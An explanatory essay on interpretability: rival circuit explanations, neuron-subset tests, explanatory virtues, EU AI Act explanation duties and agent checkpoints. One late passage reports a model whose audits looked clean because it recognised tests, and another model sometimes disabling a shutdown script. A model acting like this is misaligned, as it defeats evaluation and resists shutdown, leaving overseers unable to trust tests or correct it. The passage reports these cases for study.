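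Mahale proposes an agreement threshold for filing an explanation. The analyst lists the defensible settings, turns every resulting circuit into a statement with published code, and finds the share π* of settings that support the most common statement. The statement is fit to file at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of settings would have to agree, but the share that agreed, π*, was 41%. Even the vaguest statement in the study, which had only two possible versions, reached 73%.

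This rule is useful because nobody has to decide which settings are correct. But agreement between settings doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. Random circuits with 1,000 connections would pass with a perfect score, so the analyst should always report the score that random circuits of the same size would get. The analyst also chooses which settings to list, and a narrow list makes agreement easier. Mahale's figures come from one small model and one task, and a planned repetition on a Pythia model had not been run when the study appeared.

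### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits with few connections in common might still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model sees a list of unrelated words, then the start of the list again, and has to continue it. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

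Circuits for different bands overlapped by 37% to 76%, slightly less than repeated searches on the same band did. Someone comparing only their connections might conclude that the model copies rare words in a special way. Makou and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the core that all conditions shared. This helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with the band the connections came from.
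- In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.
- When they swapped activations between runs on different bands in these models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as for swaps within a band.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorised answer when given another. They confirmed by ablation that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In all six, the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A shorter study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying.

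Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits can't all be versions of one mechanism, because they don't succeed on the same examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, which is barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

A kappa near zero is weak evidence against a shared mechanism. Two circuits that are each right 92% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 85% of examples, with a kappa of zero. Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 93% in their larger models, about what unrelated mistakes would produce at their circuits' accuracy. Their kappa would probably be close to zero too, even though the circuits passed the transfer and swapping tests. Mahale ran neither test. About a third of the GPT-2 circuits also had only ten connections, and the least accurate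 were right barely half the time, so some may not contain a working mechanism.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method and its settings fixed for each model, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Both found that one search doesn't identify the circuit for a task. They disagree about whether the different circuits do the same job. Settling that for GPT-2 would require transfer tests on circuits that perform the task well. Even if the circuits shared one mechanism, an official file that located it in the early layers would still contradict one that located it in the late layers.

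The answer may also differ from task to task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found for variants of a single task can overlap little and work poorly on one another's examples. This suggests that a model may use different mechanisms for those variants.

### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons didn't. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

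In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the same group mattered for new questions about capitals. By the usual standards, these neurons seem to help the model recall capitals.

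Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the model's preference hardly changed. In this content-matched control, the replacement comes from an input of the same kind with different content. If the neurons had carried information about Paris, values from a question about Stockholm should have disrupted the answer. Their activations were nearly the same for every question. They supplied a constant signal that the network needed, and setting them to zero removed it. The comparison with random neurons couldn't have revealed this, because random neurons don't supply that signal.

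The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is "Simba". In three models with one to two billion weights, this made the model prefer the first-step answer on 28 of 32 questions. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

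Testing the subsets showed that the whole group was rarely needed. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened more often when the model initially had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. If a model is already close to changing its answer, many small interventions will be enough.

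In the content-matched control here, activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. But unlike the neurons in the capitals experiment, the groups affected other questions much less than their own. All these results apply only to the 12 neurons Yavuz selected in each case, and the rest of the network may contain other groups that work as well.

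### Three ways to respond

One response is to accept several explanations as long as they all predict the model's behaviour and allow people to control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. This is good enough for a user who only wants to know how to reword a prompt. It is less satisfactory for the company with the two circuits, because its rival explanations match on the cases tested so far but may imply different repairs and predict different results for the next candidate. People also need to be able to control one task without disrupting others. If removing one task's circuit damages performance on five other tasks, as in Li and Subramani's results, the explanation hasn't given the company a safe way to intervene.

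Stricter criteria can eliminate some rivals. Researchers can require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They can also require a circuit to match the model's whole output distribution rather than just rank the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues compared these two targets using another search method. When the circuits only had to get the task right, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. The stricter target is usually more relevant for generative models. But each new requirement is also an assumption about what a good explanation looks like, and a strict enough set may rule out every explanation.

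I find it most convincing to require several kinds of evidence that could fail for different reasons. Yavuz's neurons for capitals passed four checks (a large effect, a comparison with random neurons, effects that added up, and transfer to new questions), but all four relied on setting neurons to zero. Using a different type of replacement overturned the interpretation, whereas a fifth check that set neurons to zero would have added little. Makou and colleagues have a stronger case because they combined transfer tests with swaps and showed that their procedure could detect two mechanisms where two existed.

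### A procedure for reporting rivals

An analyst who presents a circuit or a group of neurons as an explanation can check for rivals as follows:

1. Before searching, write down the behaviour to be explained, the tests an explanation must pass and the kinds of mapping allowed.
2. Run the search at least three times on fresh samples, then with other defensible settings and at least one other method. If possible, add a search that penalises overlap with the circuits already found.
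3. Test each circuit using only the connections it contains. Makou and colleagues found that also keeping the other outgoing connections of its components can raise accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.
4. Turn each result into a statement by a fixed rule. Report the share that supports the most common statement, and the share for random circuits of the same size.
5. Replace activations with values from similar inputs as well as with zeros. For a small group of neurons, test every subset and report the smallest one that works and any that work without sharing a neuron.
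6. Look for an input or a swap on which the remaining rivals predict different outputs, and run it.
7. Report every rival that survives, and claim only what they have in common.

For the hiring model, the sixth step could simply be to change the name and the job title separately and measure the rejection rate each time. If only the job title matters, the circuit that runs through the name doesn't explain these decisions. If both matter, each circuit may describe part of the cause, and the company has two problems to fix.

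## Deciding whether an explanation is good enough for its use

Two explanations of a hiring model may both remain after a search for rivals and still have different strengths. One may predict more of the model's decisions, while the other is short enough for a recruiter to remember. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that explained the same network with mechanisms that can't both be right, although each explanation looked valid on its own. To help researchers choose, it proposes a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

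### The explanatory virtues

The list combines four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians judge an explanation by how probable the evidence makes it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as grounds for choosing between theories. Karl Popper wanted theories that an experiment could refute, and the physicist David Deutsch added that a good explanation is hard to vary. In the fourth tradition, Hempel emphasised laws.

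Most of the virtues have a formula. If E is the explanation and x₁, x₂, … are the outputs it has to explain (together, x), the main Bayesian ones are:

- accuracy = P(x | E)
- precision = the value of log P(x | E) that we should expect on average if E is true
- co-explanation = log [P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

An explanation has high precision when it makes narrow predictions. If it gives "no" a probability of 0.9 for a résumé, its precision is −0.47 bits, compared with −1 bit if it gives "no" a probability of 0.5. The narrower prediction is also riskier, because a "yes" would carry 3.3 bits of surprise instead of 1.

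Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation predicts several outputs together than separately. Suppose the explanation is that the model always makes the same decision on two applicants from the same firm, and is equally likely to accept both or reject both. If it rejects both, the explanation gave that result a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives only 0.25, so the co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. The formula misses part of what people mean by a unifying explanation, because a single rule that predicts every output with certainty scores log 1 = 0, the same as a lookup table of those outputs.

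To separate the rule from the table, we need a measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three: the number of things the explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a sparse autoencoder with a million features might describe an activation with three of them, while one with a thousand features might need four. The first description has fewer parts but is longer, because it takes about 20 bits to pick out each feature from a million and only about 10 from a thousand. Leaving aside the features' strengths, the first description takes about 60 bits and the second about 40.

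Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had when they proposed it. It includes success on practical tasks. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where k is its complexity. Suppose an analyst adds an exception that takes 12 bits to state and makes the observed outputs more probable by 8 bits. The score falls by 4, so the exception looks like a patch. An exception that gained 20 bits would be worth keeping. This is close to ARC's surprise accounting with the sign reversed. The score compares an explanation only with slightly edited versions of itself, so two completely different circuits could both be hard to vary. It also uses the data already at hand, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reason for disliking patches is that they predict new data badly.

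The last virtue, appealing to general laws, has no formula. A mechanistic explanation must satisfy the four conditions from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's earlier paper before any virtue counts in its favour. They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, but they don't assign them weights.

### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list to four methods:

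| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (treating similar inputs or activations as one group) | Simple and easy to test | Gives no causal steps; may fail on unusual inputs |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate; one set of features covers many activations | Analysts can add features freely; some features barely affect the output |
| Circuits | Testable by intervention | Seldom connected to one another or to general laws |
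| Compact proofs | Measure accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody knows how to get useful bounds for large models |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgements of what each method takes into account. A particular circuit could still be better than a particular proof.

Circuits also show how criteria can conflict within one method. Researchers often want a circuit to be complete, meaning that removing any set of its components K has about the same effect on the circuit C as on the whole model M:

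|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

Suppose a model has one component that performs the task and a backup that takes over if the first fails. A circuit without the backup may work perfectly in ordinary runs. But if an experimenter removes the main component from both the model and the circuit, the model might still be right 90% of the time while the circuit drops to 50%. To be complete, the circuit must include the backup, even though the backup plays no part in the outputs that most people want explained. Researchers also want circuits to be minimal, with no unnecessary components, but a circuit can't always be faithful, complete and minimal at once.

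### When the simpler account is less accurate

Suppose explanation A of the hiring model is that it rejects people whose last job was more senior. This takes 20 bits to state and correctly predicts 85% of decisions. Explanation B adds dozens of conditions, takes 400 bits and predicts 93%. If each comes with its own error rate, A leaves 0.61 bits of surprise per decision and B leaves 0.37. Adding the length of each explanation gives:

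| Decisions to explain | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 630 bits | 766 bits |
| 10,000 | 6,118 bits | 4,059 bits |

A is better for a thousand decisions and B for ten thousand, although neither explanation has changed. The company can discard a third explanation that is longer and less accurate than A, but it can't use the formula to decide whether A or B suits its purpose. A recruiter can keep A in mind while reading applications. An auditor may need B if A's mistakes fall mostly on one small group of applicants, because an average of 85% wouldn't show that pattern.

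A failed test should count against an explanation only for uses that depend on what the test measures. If an explanation predicts a model's decisions well but its proposed circuit fails an interchange test, a recruiter can still use the predictions, but a developer has no good reason to edit that circuit.

### What users need besides truth

Schneider's survey adds requirements that concern an explanation's use more than its truth. One is verifiability, because if readers can't check an explanation, a wrong one may lead them to reject a correct output or accept a false one. An explanation that takes an hour to check is also little help if the reader has only a minute. Another requirement is interactivity. A generated picture contains millions of bits, too many for anyone to explain every detail, so users need to be able to ask about the part they care about.

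Security and cost are reasons to explain less. In a study of price negotiations, people asked a language model for its decision criteria and used the answers to get better deals. A company's competitors can also train their own models on its model's outputs, as the developers of Alpaca did with one of OpenAI's models. Outputs that include explanations are even more useful for this. Schneider also cites a comparison in which the best explanation method scored only 20% better than the worst, which just displayed probabilities. A company should check that a complicated method beats a simple one before paying for it.

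These requirements can conflict. If a company publishes the phrases that lead its model to reject people, applicants will delete them from their applications. But a rejected candidate may need the same information to contest the decision. A reasonable compromise is to give candidates the reasons that applied to them and let an auditor see the full criteria in confidence.

### One false statement and four standards

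Suppose a company uses a model to summarise job applications. One summary says a candidate has no management experience, although her résumé says she "ran a team of twelve" at a warehouse. The recruiter reads only the summary and rejects her.

The recruiter needs to know whether to trust the statement. An explanation that shows the relevant lines of the résumé beside the statement would be enough, because anyone can compare them in a few seconds. A fluent self-explanation, such as "the candidate lists only operational roles", could make the false statement more convincing. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

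The developer needs to know what to change. If the false statement appears in 12 of 30 summaries, but in only 1 of 30 after the developer replaces "ran a team" with "managed a team", that suggests the model misses management experience described in other words. The company can't rewrite every résumé, so the developer still needs a change to the instructions or the training that prevents the error on résumés not used in the investigation, without spoiling the correct summaries. If the developer finds one, the rest of the mechanism can be left unexplained.

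A scientist would still want to know why models make this kind of mistake. A satisfactory answer would predict which phrasings other models will miss, identify the mechanism and rule out other explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field has too few general principles of this kind. They compare listing a network's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved. The induction head, a component that helps continue repeated patterns, is a better example for the field to follow because researchers have found it at work in many tasks.

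The auditor needs an explanation that others can check. Mahale considers an audit worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion, and circuit-based explanations have so far not met that standard. In the European Union, the law also determines what the company must document.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. We assume that the summary tool is one of them.

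The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(b) requires a description of "the general logic of the AI system", its algorithms, the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures that deployers (the organisations that use the system) need for "the interpretation of the outputs". Point 3 covers the system's limits, its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. None of these points mentions activations or circuits. A provider could describe the model's design and report how often its summaries contain false statements without explaining any single summary.

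Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in an individual decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). The deployer, in this case the employer, must provide them. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that EU data protection law already requires some form of explanation, citing the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

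Consumer groups want explanations that are good enough for people to contest a decision, and BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for this. The rejected candidate could contest hers if the employer told her that the recruiter relied on a summary that said she had no management experience. She could then point to the line in her application about her team of twelve, whereas a circuit diagram of the model wouldn't help her show the mistake.

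*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's provisions into properties such as faithfulness and robustness, then ranks explanation methods by them. SHAP does well for Article 86. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values can't reliably show whether a change to the input would have helped, which is often what a rejected person wants to know. The proposed explanation cards would partly remedy this by stating the limits of each explanation alongside it.

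In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers the documentation duty but not Article 86, which is in another chapter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats December 2027 as the date when the right takes practical effect. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers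 of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Measurable tasks or full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether their field should pursue the complete explanation the scientist needs or the partial one the developer can accept. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now pick a "proxy task", a measurable problem where success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal, and try the simplest methods first.

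In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's existing tests found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the network to learn that the tests were misleading. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

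The team also criticises its own work from 2024, when it judged sparse autoencoders largely by how well they reconstructed activations. Nobody could say how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. Practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from the features to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

Critics reply that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have named a practical task for their theories before developing them. Researchers who must show results within weeks may never attempt a question that takes ten years. A score can also improve without any gain in understanding. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a test but miss real deception.

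They answer that some tasks, such as auditing games, themselves test understanding. They accept that some researchers should pursue basic science, but think too many already prefer it. Others who agree with them add that most progress in any field comes from small improvements.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the larger ambition by arguing that sciences that look for general laws have tended to advance faster. ARC's work suggests another reason. If a model might do something catastrophic once in a billion uses, or only on inputs it can clearly distinguish from tests, there may be no realistic task on which to check a method, in which case only an understanding of the network could justify confidence.

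The pragmatic standard is right for the recruiter and the developer because they can measure whether an explanation helps. It also guards against disappointments like the one Karvonen and colleagues found, where three sophisticated tools added nothing to what could be learned from reading the conversation. The ambitious aim matters most for behaviour that can't be tested, but its importance doesn't justify trusting a current explanation that has failed the tests we do have.

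### Explaining an action before it happens

An AI agent, which acts by operating other software, might send the rejection itself instead of leaving the decision to a recruiter. Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that explaining an agent's action afterwards is inadequate, because the action may be impossible to undo. Yang wants models to produce intermediate results, called checkpoints, that people can read without special tools and change with predictable effects. In Yang's example, an agent handling a customer's refund request produces the amount as a checkpoint, so the company can inspect and correct it before the agent continues.

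Yang considers several alternatives. A written chain of thought can be read only after the model has generated it, and it may not reflect the computation behind it. A single checkpoint isn't enough to locate a mistake in a long computation. Making every part of the network readable would reduce its capacity too much. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Networks use these extra directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and would lose that capacity if each concept's direction had to be at right angles to all the others.

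The proposed solution combines neural networks with explicit rules, so that the steps of the rules serve as checkpoints. Yang acknowledges that most existing systems of this kind are small and limited to one task. A general version would need a vocabulary of concepts for every subject, which the Cyc project has tried to build since the 1980s. Some knowledge is also hard to express as exact rules. For example, whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree, unlike whether a line of code has valid syntax.

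Yang is right that an explanation can't prevent a loss if it arrives after the money has gone, but a company can check a model's output before an agent acts on it. An ordinary language model writes an instruction such as "refund $500" before other software carries it out, so the company can hold the instruction for approval. Yang objects that checking finished text only lets people reject it, not find and correct the computation responsible. Internal checkpoints do give developers that advantage, but a company that only wants to stop a bad payment doesn't need them.

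A readable checkpoint can also give a false sense of security. Yang requires later steps to depend on the checkpoint, but those steps could also depend on other information. A hiring agent might record "management experience: none" at a checkpoint and still base its decision partly on the candidate's name. To detect this, testers would have to change the name while keeping the checkpoint fixed and see whether the decision changes.

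Even so, recording that statement with the résumé lines it came from would help the candidate who ran a team of twelve. A person or another program could compare the two before the agent sent a rejection, and correct the error without knowing why the model made it.
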